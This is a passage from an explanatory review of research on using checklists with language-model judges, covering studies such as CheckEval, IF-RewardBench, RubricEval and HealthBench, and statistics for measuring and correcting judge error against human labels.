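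In direct scoring, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant improvement. One likely reason is that the experts often disagreed. Their scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier half of InFoBench and 0.52 on the harder half, so even a perfect judge would often differ from their rounded average. The sample was also less than a third as large.

Selective use doesn't save money in this form, since the judge has to evaluate every case ten times to find out which ones need a checklist. A cheaper version might run the judge twice, once with each order of the responses, and use the checklist only when the two verdicts conflict.

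### No checklist type won throughout

On LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, out of seven options. GPT-4o did worst with self-refined checklists, and Qwen2.5 7B with half-length ones. This is fairly good evidence that some kind of checklist helps in pairwise comparison, though Furuhashi and colleagues describe the gains for small judges as slight.

The best type of checklist depended on the judge. *Ticking* was best for three judges, *Specify* and *Self-refine* were best for two each, and Qwen2.5 32B did equally well with the half-length and the longer checklists.

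In direct scoring, some checklist types raised each judge's agreement with the experts and others lowered it, compared with using no checklist. Roughly the same pattern would appear if checklists had no effect, because the highest and lowest of seven noisy results would usually be among the six from checklists. *Specify* was the best option for GPT-4o on both tasks, which makes it a reasonable first choice for a strong judge, but the evidence is thin.

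### Removing one item at a time

Furuhashi and colleagues also looked for the items that caused the trouble, using only their smallest judge, Qwen2.5 7B. They first compared the judge's average score with the human average, with and without the checklist:

Δ_all = |human − without checklist| − |human − with checklist|

A strongly negative value marks an unhelpful checklist. They then removed each item in turn:

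Δ_item = |human − full checklist| − |human − checklist without the item|

A positive Δ_item means the judge's score moved closer to the human score after the item was removed. Suppose the experts' average score is 4.0, and the judge gives 3.9 without a checklist and 2.2 with one. Then Δ_all is 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7. If removing one item raises the judge's score to 2.6, Δ_item is 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4, and the item counts as harmful.

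In the unhelpful checklists, 42% of the LLMBar items and 41% of the InFoBench items were harmful in this sense, though most of the effects were small. Furuhashi and colleagues read the 204 items with the largest harmful effects and considered 87% of them sound. About 10% covered too narrow a part of the response.

For InFoBench, the researchers could also compare the model-written items with items that experts wrote for the same requests. Of the 102 harmful items they examined, meaning those that moved the judge away from the experts' scores, 75 (74%) matched an expert's item, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful items (52%). So the harmful items were, if anything, more like the experts' items than the helpful ones were.

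Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that the problem may lie in the human scores, because people use unclear and shifting criteria when they give overall scores. The low agreement among the InFoBench experts supports this, since no checklist score can match both experts when their scores for the same response differ by a point.

But some of the items look poor, even if each is a sensible question by itself. One InFoBench request is to identify the programming language of a line of code. Two of the checklist items are whether the response identifies the `printf` function as characteristic of C, and whether it recognizes the C-style syntax of the conditional. A response that said only "C" would be right but would fail both items. The experts gave the response being graded 5 out of 5. Qwen2.5 7B gave it the same score without a checklist, but a lower one with the checklist.

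A third possibility is that the items and the human scores are both fine, but a 7-billion-parameter judge uses the items badly. It may answer them wrongly, or take two points off for a detail that a person would hardly notice. Repeating the analysis with GPT-4o would have helped to separate this explanation from the other two, but Furuhashi and colleagues didn't do that.

If removing an item shifted the score at random, up to half of all items would count as harmful, which makes the figure of about 40% less alarming. The researchers also picked these checklists for their bad results, so almost any change to them would tend to bring the score closer to the human one. The reverse effect may help explain why all 56 items in the helpful InFoBench checklists counted as helpful.

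### CheckEval

The experiments above kept the judge's overall verdict. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, replaced it with the share of "yes" answers. Their checklists are general ones, and they build them in four steps:

1. People divide a quality into parts. For the fluency of a summary, these are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability.
2. They write a few questions for the parts, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
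3. GPT-4o adds questions from other angles ("Are all sentences complete?") and more detailed ones ("Are proper nouns spelled correctly?").
4. GPT-4o removes questions that are redundant, that belong to another quality, or for which "yes" wouldn't mean better.

For fluency, the checklist grew from 4 human-written questions to 39, and 35 remained after the last step. The judge answers the questions in batches, and a text with 28 "yes" answers out of 35 scores 0.80.

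Lee and colleagues compared checklist-based grading with G-Eval, a widely used prompt that describes the quality being judged and asks for a single score. They tested 12 judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4 Turbo, on two main datasets with human ratings: SummEval (news summaries) and Topical-Chat (replies in conversations about a given fact). With the checklist, the judges' average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval, and their average Pearson correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.56 on Topical-Chat.

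Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the checklist's advantage. When Lee and colleagues averaged three G-Eval scores sampled from Mistral Large, the correlation with human ratings on Topical-Chat barely changed. Learning a weight for each checklist question from human ratings also made no consistent difference.

The tasks are very different from most chatbot use. Most of the evidence comes from summaries, and the Topical-Chat replies are short turns of small talk that people rated for qualities such as naturalness. None of the items check whether a response did what a particular user asked.

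### Why agreement between judges rose so much more

Lee and colleagues also report that agreement between judges rose by 0.45 on average, which matches the average gain in Krippendorff's alpha over six overlapping groups of judges. For all 12 judges together, alpha rose by 0.39.

A checklist can raise agreement between judges much more than it raises their correlation with people, because judges can give different scores while ranking responses in the same order. Suppose one judge gives three summaries 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. Their scores correlate perfectly with each other and with any human ranking in the same order, yet the judges never give the same score. Yes/no questions leave much less room than a 1–5 scale for such differences in strictness, so a checklist can remove disagreement that was never lowering the correlation with people.

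Even when judges disagree at random, removing the noise raises the correlation by less than one might expect. A standard formula in measurement theory is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × human reliability)

where the true correlation is the one that scores without random error would have. With a true correlation of 0.7 and a human reliability of 0.6, raising the judge's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the observed correlation only from 0.38 to 0.51.

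Judges can also agree with each other while measuring something different from what people rated. Lee and colleagues had three people answer the checklists for 20 summaries, and the resulting scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the gap between judges' scores and human ratings comes from a mismatch between the checklists and the ratings, which a better judge can't fix.

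The size of the agreement gain also depends heavily on the statistic. Lee and colleagues give Fleiss' kappa as well, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. To check whether the gain came just from having two possible answers, they also reduced G-Eval's scores to high and low. These are the results for all 12 judges, using the better of two cut-off points for the reduced scores:

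| Dataset and statistic | G-Eval | G-Eval, high or low | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, alpha | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| SummEval, kappa | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Topical-Chat, alpha | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat, kappa | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

With only two categories and no missing answers, alpha and kappa should be almost identical, as they are for CheckEval. They are far apart for the reduced G-Eval scores, which suggests a problem with how alpha was calculated for the baseline. Measured by kappa, the checklist's advantage over the reduced scores is 0.20 on SummEval and only 0.06 on Topical-Chat. It is also easier to agree on whether words are spelled correctly than on how fluent a text is, so the agreement figures are not directly comparable. The checklist probably does improve agreement, but by less than 0.45.

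### Strong and weak judges

Averages over many judges hide a large difference between strong and weak ones. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) gave judges increasingly detailed grading instructions. The shortest prompt asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. The next named a criterion, such as "logicality", and the longest defined it and described each score. These are graded rubrics, so the study tests the value of detail, not of yes/no questions. It covers 34 criteria from eight datasets.

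For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion raised the average correlation with people from 0.41 to 0.47, and the full description added nothing. Smaller judges gained more from the description, except Phi-3 Medium, which got worse. Descriptions helped most with unusual criteria, raising the average correlation by 0.06 to 0.07 on two datasets of short stories with criteria such as surprise and empathy. A strong judge can rate coherence reasonably well without a description, but it needs one to apply "surprise" as a particular group of annotators meant it.

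*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) was broader, testing 25 open judges and 15 ways of prompting them on four datasets of human pairwise choices. Here too, weaker judges tended to gain more from elaborate prompts. The table compares the three studies.

| Change in the prompt | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| From one score to CheckEval's checklist (Spearman, SummEval) | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.24 to 0.41 | GPT-4 Turbo: 0.51 to 0.52 |
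| From a criterion's name to a full description (Pearson) | Llama 3 8B: 0.29 to 0.35 | GPT-4 Turbo: 0.47 to 0.47 |
| From a plain prompt to the best of 14 others (accuracy) | Llama 3 8B: +8.7 points | Llama 3.1 405B: +3.2 points |

The last row overstates the gains because it uses the best prompt for each judge and dataset, chosen after the results were known. It also includes many methods unrelated to checklists.

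GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern. It benefited from selective use with every type of checklist, and CheckEval raised its correlation on SummEval from 0.32 to 0.50. But it had done worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini with G-Eval's prompt, which suggests that the prompt suited it poorly. A checklist may help whenever a judge is underperforming, whether from lack of ability or a poor prompt.

### Questions about the request and questions about quality

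One method in the study by Liu, Shi and colleagues resembles a checklist. The judge first writes up to three questions about what a good response to the instruction would do, then uses them to compare the two responses. In their example, the user asks for the most common word in a sentence where "from", "a" and "perspective" each appear twice. One response lists those three words. The other states in a full sentence that the most common word is "humans", which is wrong. One of the judge's questions is whether there can be more than one most common word, which points it to the right response.

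These questions raised the 25 judges' average accuracy from 66.2% to 67.1%. The gain was largest on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%.

By contrast, when the judge was asked to compare the responses on general aspects, such as accuracy and fluency, and considered each one separately before deciding, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell to 42.3%, well below chance. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.5%. The polished response in an adversarial pair is usually the wrong one, so a judge that gives credit for polish will be misled. People also like polish in ordinary responses, so giving credit for it there can help the judge match their preferences.

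WildBench's judging prompt also made GPT-4o more accurate than a plain prompt did on MT-Bench (84.0% against 79.8%) but less accurate on the adversarial pairs (75.5% against 84.5%). The prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard had the same effect. These datasets don't come with WildBench's reviewed checklists, so the result mainly reflects the rest of its prompt. Still, it shows that a prompt can help a judge predict preference while making it worse at judging instruction following.

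It also matters what the judge breaks into parts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported the candidate. A correct but incomplete candidate was supposed to count as partly supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers each, accuracy was as follows:

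| Instruction to the judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate into claims and check each one | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Grade the candidate as a whole, using a short rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the reference into claims and look for each one | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

A list of what an answer contains doesn't show what the answer leaves out. A checklist written from the user's request works more like the third method, because it lists what the answer should contain.

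The third method had an easy test, though, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only half of the reference's short answers, which is the kind of gap this method checks for. When models wrote the answers instead, the method marked most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete.

### Tests on 2026 models

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The judges graded once with the human annotators' original guidelines and once with the same guidelines rewritten as a list of separate criteria. They gave one overall score both times, so the experiment tests a list as guidance.

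The checklist did not clearly improve agreement with human ratings. On SummEval, Kendall's tau with expert ratings fell from 0.50 to 0.48, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement was unchanged to three decimal places on the other two datasets, Topical-Chat and a set of medical conversations. All five judges used little or no reasoning, so the result may not hold at higher reasoning settings.

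Han and Kim then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, this raised agreement between judges by 0.07 but did not change agreement with the experts. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria barely changed agreement between judges but produced slightly higher agreement with the experts. A model that clarifies an ambiguous criterion has to pick one meaning, and without human labels it can't determine which one the annotators had in mind.

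Separate verdicts have a clearer effect on how consistently judges rank models. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and had three judges grade 16 models on them. With WildBench's single scores, two of the judges gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. With a separate yes/no verdict on each checklist item, every pair of judges agreed on the rank of at least 14. All three judges ranked the models identically after the researchers removed about a third of the items, such as those that every model passed.

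Without item verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2. With them, all three judges agreed on first place, which suggests that item verdicts leave less room for a judge to favor models from its own family. But the rankings were already nearly the same, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.986, so the improvement is mostly in the order of closely ranked models. The researchers also selected the items using the same 16 models that they then ranked.

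*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, reports a larger change from replacing scores on a few broad dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question. The correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Neither benchmark compared the methods with human labels, so the results show better reliability but leave validity untested.

How close model judges come to the level of agreement among people depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges graded the same answers on several criteria. The judges' agreement with people reached 88% of the agreement among people on the quality of answers to factual questions about culture, but 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria.

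### When to use one

A checklist is most worth using when the judge is small, a stronger model writes the items, and the aim is to check whether responses meet the request. The gain can then be large, and the main risk is an item that demands something the user didn't ask for. A list of requirements adds little when predicting which response people will like, and general questions about quality work better.

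With a strong judge, a checklist will probably raise accuracy by a point or two at most, and may not raise it at all. A gain that small is hard to verify. If a checklist changes the verdict on 10% of pairs and the new verdict is right in 60% of those cases, accuracy rises by 2 points. A developer would need about 1,900 labeled pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than twice as many as Furuhashi and colleagues had. For strong judges, the better reasons to use separate verdicts are that different judges agree more on how models rank and that the developer can see which requirements a model misses.

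## How often model judges and people agree on single items

The direct way to test a judge's verdicts on single items is to have people answer the same items and count the matches. In most studies that have done this, judges are good at identifying met requirements but much worse at identifying unmet ones.

### Experts, crowd workers and GPT-4

Qin and colleagues ran an early test of this agreement on 50 InFoBench requests, using responses from five models from 2023. Three experts in language technology answered every checklist item, and their majority answer was the standard for comparison. GPT-4 and three crowd workers then answered the same items, with the crowd workers also deciding by majority.

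| Annotator | Accuracy, easy requests | Accuracy, hard requests | Accuracy, all | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | (standard) | (standard) | (standard) | $1,416 | 24 hours |
| Crowd workers | 90% | 81% | 84% | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 87% | 89% | $19.40 | 1 hour |

Based on this result, Qin and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the whole benchmark. They don't report how often a single expert matched the majority, so it isn't clear how far 89% is from human performance.

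Small error rates on items add up when an evaluator compares responses. Qin and colleagues used the verdicts to decide which of two responses to a request met more items, or whether they tied. GPT-4's verdicts gave the same result as the experts' in only 59% of pairs. In 38%, either GPT-4 or the experts found a tie while the other found a winner, and in 3% they chose opposite winners. Crowd workers chose the opposite winner from the experts in 13.7% of pairs.

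The experts also agreed with one another more when they used a checklist. Their chance-corrected agreement on which response was better was 0.28 when they scored each response from 1 to 5 and 0.53 when they answered checklist items. They always did the scoring first, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the responses better by the time they used the checklist.

### IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) is a much larger test, from a team that includes some of the researchers who made ComplexBench. It has 842 requests and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Of the requests, 393 are single messages, 202 are conversations of several turns, and 247 come with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer gives the model. The average checklist has 5.4 items.

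Two annotators independently judged each response, except on items that an existing program could check. They gave the same verdict 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Another person rechecked every disagreement and about a third of the other verdicts. In a later round, annotators matched the final labels on 95% of items, with a kappa of 0.87.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether judges could rank several responses to the same request. They used only pairs in which one response was better under the partial-order rule, and had two annotators confirm each pair. The responses to each request all came from one model, so that differences in writing style would have little effect on the ranking.

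The table shows F1 for each kind of verdict and Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the human ranking. For the "people" row, a new group of annotators did the same task as the model judge.

| Judge | F1, met items | F1, violated items | Tau, item verdicts | Tau, overall comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
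| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean that Gemini 3 Pro put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 88% for people. The leading open models, at about 0.4, would get 70% right.

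### How met items hide missed violations

Nearly every judge scores well in the first column because 74.6% of the items in IF-RewardBench are met. A judge that always answered "met" would be right on 74.6% of items. Its F1 would be about 0.85 for met items, slightly above Llama 3.3 70B's, and zero for violated items.

The gap between the two F1 columns somewhat exaggerates the problem, because F1 is lower for the rarer verdict even when a judge is equally accurate on both. A judge that got 10% of each kind wrong would have an F1 of 0.93 for met items and 0.82 for violated ones.

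The two F1 scores and the share of met items are enough to work out roughly how each judge would do on 1,000 items, of which 746 are met and 254 violated:

| Judge | Met items confirmed | Violations caught | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 710 (95%) | 172 (68%) | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 707 (95%) | 151 (59%) | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 715 (96%) | 94 (37%) | 81% |
| Always "met" | 746 (100%) | 0 | 75% |

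These counts are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 for each request separately and then averaged the results. But they show that people and both judges are about equally good at confirming met items, and differ almost entirely in how many violations they catch. Even people miss about a third of the violations. Overall accuracy reflects little of this, with Gemini 3 Pro only two points behind people.

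Missed violations raise every model's checklist score, especially a weak model's. Suppose a judge confirms 95% of met items and wrongly accepts 41% of violated ones, as Gemini 3 Pro does in the table. A model that truly meets 90% of items will still score about 90%, because the violations the judge misses roughly offset the met items it rejects. A model that truly meets 60% will score about 73%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to about 16, although the better model still ranks first. The order could change if one model's violations were harder to spot than the other's.

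### Item verdicts or overall comparisons

Every judge that Wen and colleagues tested both ways ranked responses more accurately by item verdicts than by comparing whole responses in pairs. But the test is biased toward item verdicts, because the correct ranking also comes from item verdicts. The judges also had no checklist when they compared whole responses, so they had to find the requirements themselves.

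The advantage of item verdicts over overall comparisons mostly disappears on single-message requests, where finding the requirements is easiest. Gemini 3 Flash's tau was 0.561 with item verdicts and 0.589 with overall comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2 also did slightly better with overall comparisons, GPT-5 mini did equally well both ways, and GLM-4.6 still did better with item verdicts. For Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini, the benefit of item verdicts came from longer conversations and system prompts.

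One cause is that about a fifth of the requests with system prompts come from a dataset in which the user often asks for something the system prompt forbids. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges preferred the response that obeyed the user. On these requests, DeepSeek V3.2's overall comparisons had a tau of −0.47, far worse than chance. A checklist states the correct requirement, so the judge doesn't have to resolve the conflict.

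Wen and colleagues got the opposite result in a second test. They collected 300 new requests with eight responses each, had judges pick the best response, and used human labels to measure what share of the request's requirements it met. Eight of the 12 judges made better choices with overall comparisons than with item verdicts. GPT-5 mini's choices, for example, met 85.7% of requirements with overall comparisons and 83.8% with item verdicts. The differences are small, and ties may explain them. Several responses often had the same checklist score, and the researchers then averaged the quality of the tied responses.

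These results support using item verdicts to find which requirements a response misses, and using them when a request's requirements are hard to identify. They don't show that item verdicts are better for choosing the best of several good responses.

### Items and responses that are hard to judge

Judges did best on items about numbers and format, which have fairly clear standards. They did worst on items about style and situation, which require understanding social context. These items also had the largest gaps between judges and people. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict may be too coarse for them. Requirements that depend on one another, such as a sequence of steps or a choice between branches, were harder than independent ones.

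Judges were also worse at ranking responses from stronger models, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the responses' higher quality and smaller differences. Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, its "violated" verdicts are less reliable for stronger models. With Gemini 3 Pro's approximate error rates and the benchmark's mix of items, about 80% of these verdicts would be correct. For a model that met 95% of its requirements, only 38% would be correct, because the judge would have few real violations to find and many met items to fail by mistake. A developer who uses a checklist to find a strong model's faults should therefore read the failed items before trying to fix the model.

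Extra computation helped some judges. GLM-4.6's tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284 when the researchers turned off its reasoning, and rose to 0.484 when they used the majority verdict from five judgments of each response. Voting barely helped Qwen3 32B, a smaller model.

### Items on which judges disagree

Newer models have since replaced the best judges in IF-RewardBench, and all of its results depend on how hard its items are. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for harder items. They took items from existing checklist benchmarks and had four models grade them. They dropped the items on which all four agreed and had the models grade the rest again, one at a time. Items on which the four now agreed went into the easy set. For the others, two stronger models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments, and the items on which those two agreed went into the hard set.

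This produced 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard items. The results use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met items and its accuracy on violated items. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
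| o3 | – | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, the judge in many published checklist results, did little better than chance on the hard items. These items aren't typical, because the benchmark leaves out those that every model found obvious. Models also helped write the labels, including o3, which gives o3 an unfair advantage. When two people labeled a sample of 160 items, they agreed with the benchmark's label on 85%, so differences of a few points among the top scores mean little.

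On a separate set of 506 human-labeled items, the four models' verdict was right 96.6% of the time when they agreed, but the majority verdict was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Anyone short of human labels could therefore run several judges and have a person review the items on which the judges disagree.

### HealthBench and its physicians

Even experts often disagree about the correct verdict on medical items. OpenAI's HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, who judged whether responses met one of the benchmark's 34 shared "consensus" criteria. Nearly every case has verdicts from two physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that they disagree in 22.5% of cases.

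OpenAI measured how well its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter* reports a repeat of this check on 3,000 cases from September 2026 or later. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on these cases, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681.

A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another without having better medical judgment. Suppose each physician disagrees with the profession's usual view on 15% of items, independently of the others. Two physicians would then agree on 74.5% of items. A model that always gives the usual view would agree with each of them on 85%, whether or not that view is correct.

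The disagreement also limits how high any grader can score, because when two physicians give opposite verdicts, a grader must contradict one of them. With 77% of the verdicts "met" and physicians disagreeing on 22.5% of cases, the highest possible macro-F1 is about 0.86. A grader that always answered "met" would get 0.43. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which is well above that but still well below the maximum.

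Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly physicians grade account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to individual cases. The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Clearer requests might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

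The physicians judged only the 34 shared criteria, so comparing GPT-4.1 with them doesn't directly test its verdicts on the conversation-specific criteria, which are the large majority.

People apparently agree no more often on specific criteria than on shared ones. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently judged a response to each conversation and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items (kappa 0.51), close to the 77.5% agreement on HealthBench's shared criteria.

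### Newer judges with the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three newer, low-priced judges on human-labeled criteria from seven datasets. Two of the datasets, HealthBench and RiceChem, have yes/no items. RiceChem is a set of chemistry answers that teaching assistants graded.

| Judge | RiceChem | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
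| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

These are plain accuracies, and the HealthBench ones are not very impressive. Always answering "met" would score about 77% if the sample has the same share of met items as the full set.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and no text. One of them, Jev, was about as accurate on the yes/no items as the three judges and cost a small fraction as much. Using Jev for the easy items and passing the uncertain ones to a more expensive judge barely improved accuracy, because the judges were mostly wrong on the same items. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the other judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies made these errors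 too.

Most of these data are ratings on a scale, so the overlap may differ for yes/no items. Some of the shared "errors" may be problems with the labels, since human raters can follow conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions. Either way, agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. RubricEval's unanimous verdicts were nearly always right, but its items test instruction following, where the correct answer is usually easier to establish than it is for essay quality.

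The overlap also matters for studies that measure a judge's accuracy against stronger models' verdicts. If the judge and the stronger models make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct and inflate the judge's measured accuracy.

### A test with known answers

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, September 2026) avoided human disagreement by using answers whose correct verdicts were certain. Zhu built 210 answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained a random selection of the claims, usually with a sentence on the same subject that said something else in place of each missing claim.

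Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged every item. It gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the items. It marked 10.4% of absent claims as present (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and 0.1% of present claims as absent. Nearly all of its 85 errors therefore favored the answers, and the errors raised the average score by about half a point out of ten.

In one case, the question was how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The judge marked the claim "the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve" as present. The answer mentioned that expansion cools the refrigerant, but not the valve. The judge may have filled in the missing step from its training data.

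The errors were concentrated in a few items. Of the 130 different items, 96 had no errors, and the worst five had 25 of the 85 errors. Rewriting those five might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

Real responses are probably harder to judge than Zhu's answers, which repeat the checklist's claims word for word. Judging Zhu's answers is therefore closer to finding a sentence than to deciding whether a paraphrase is accurate. That may be one reason Haiku wrongly accepted 10% of absent claims, while the far stronger Gemini 3 Pro accepted about 40% of violations in IF-RewardBench.

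### When judges are too strict

Model judges are often more lenient than people, but not always. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and two people graded the same answers. The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those that people rejected. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but left out detail.

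These were verdicts on whole answers, and the difference in task may explain the difference in direction. A judge given a complete official answer can check a response for everything it leaves out, while a judge given a short checklist item has to find evidence in a long response and may accept something that is only related to the requirement. There is too little evidence to settle this, so an evaluator has to measure a judge's leniency on the task at hand.

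### Why internal consistency is not enough

Human labels are expensive, and some evaluators report statistics that don't need them. One is KR-20, which psychologists use to measure how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. For a checklist with K items, it is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) / s²]

Here p_j is the share of responses that the judge marks as meeting item *j*, and s² is the variance of the total scores.

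Zhu calculated KR-20 twice, getting 0.5223 from Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct verdicts. Because a judge that made no mistakes would get practically the same result as Haiku, the first number alone doesn't show that Haiku is an unreliable judge.

KR-20 depends on how much the answers' totals vary. In Zhu's data, about 55% of the answers meet the average item, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25 per item and sums to about 2.5 over the ten items. The variance of the correct totals is 4.7, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7), or about 0.52. If all the answers were equally good, their totals would differ only by chance, the variance would fall to about 2.5, and KR-20 would be close to zero even with perfect verdicts.

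In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had almost the same KR-20, 0.45 and 0.46, because the second judge graded answers that varied more in quality.

Errors can raise KR-20 when they cluster in the same answers. If Haiku's errors had been random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47. But they tended to occur in the same answers, which made those answers' scores look consistently high and brought KR-20 back up to 0.52.

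Zhu found a similar problem with two statistics that evaluators could mistake for the accuracy of pass/fail decisions. When every verdict was correct, one ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85. All three statistics can be useful for studying a checklist or a set of responses, but none of them measures the judge's accuracy.

### What an evaluator should report

Zhu recommends reporting two error rates against known or human verdicts: the share of violated items that the judge accepts and the share of met items that it rejects. An evaluator should report both rates for the whole checklist and for each item. If a report includes a statistic such as KR-20, it should also give the same statistic for the correct verdicts and describe how much the responses vary.

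Unusable output needs reporting too. With a pass mark of five out of ten items, Haiku made the right pass/fail decision on 92.8% of the answers for which it returned usable verdicts. Counting the other 30 answers as errors lowers that to 79.5%.

The evaluator should also state which human labels the test used, because dropping disputed cases raises a judge's measured agreement with people. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 4 31B's preferences with clinicians' preferences on pairs of medical answers. The judge's kappa was 0.58 on the 576 pairs where all the clinicians agreed, but 0.36 on the full set of 1,325 pairs, where it was compared with the clinicians' most common choice.

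For estimating a judge's false-accept rate, the number of violations in the sample matters more than the total number of labels. If a model meets 90% of its requirements, 100 labeled items will contain only about ten violations. A judge that accepts two of those ten has a measured false-accept rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%. Adding responses from weaker models is a simple way to find more violations, though these may be easier to spot. Errors also tend to cluster within a request, so the interval should be computed with requests, not items, as the independent units.

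With both error rates, an evaluator can correct the checklist score itself:

true share met = (measured share − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

*Does the Citation Matter* applies this correction to a closely related yes/no question, whether a cited web page supports a statement in one of Google's AI summaries. An automated classifier answered "yes" for 47.1% of statements. On 100 statements that people also checked, it accepted 9% of the unsupported ones and rejected 24% of the supported ones. The corrected share of supported statements is (0.471 − 0.091) / (1 − 0.091 − 0.239), or 56.7%.

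The correction removes the expected bias but adds uncertainty. The 95% interval for the uncorrected share was narrow, from 46.1% to 48.2%, because the classifier had judged more than 12,000 statements. The correction widened it to between 45.3% and 68.6%, because the error rates were estimated from only 100 human-labeled statements. Narrowing it again would take more human labels, since more automatic verdicts would hardly change it.

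## Checklists written by people and by models

A judge can answer every item on a checklist correctly and still choose the worse response if the checklist contains the wrong questions. Researchers measure this error separately from the judge's wrong answers by keeping the judge and the responses the same and changing only who writes the checklist.

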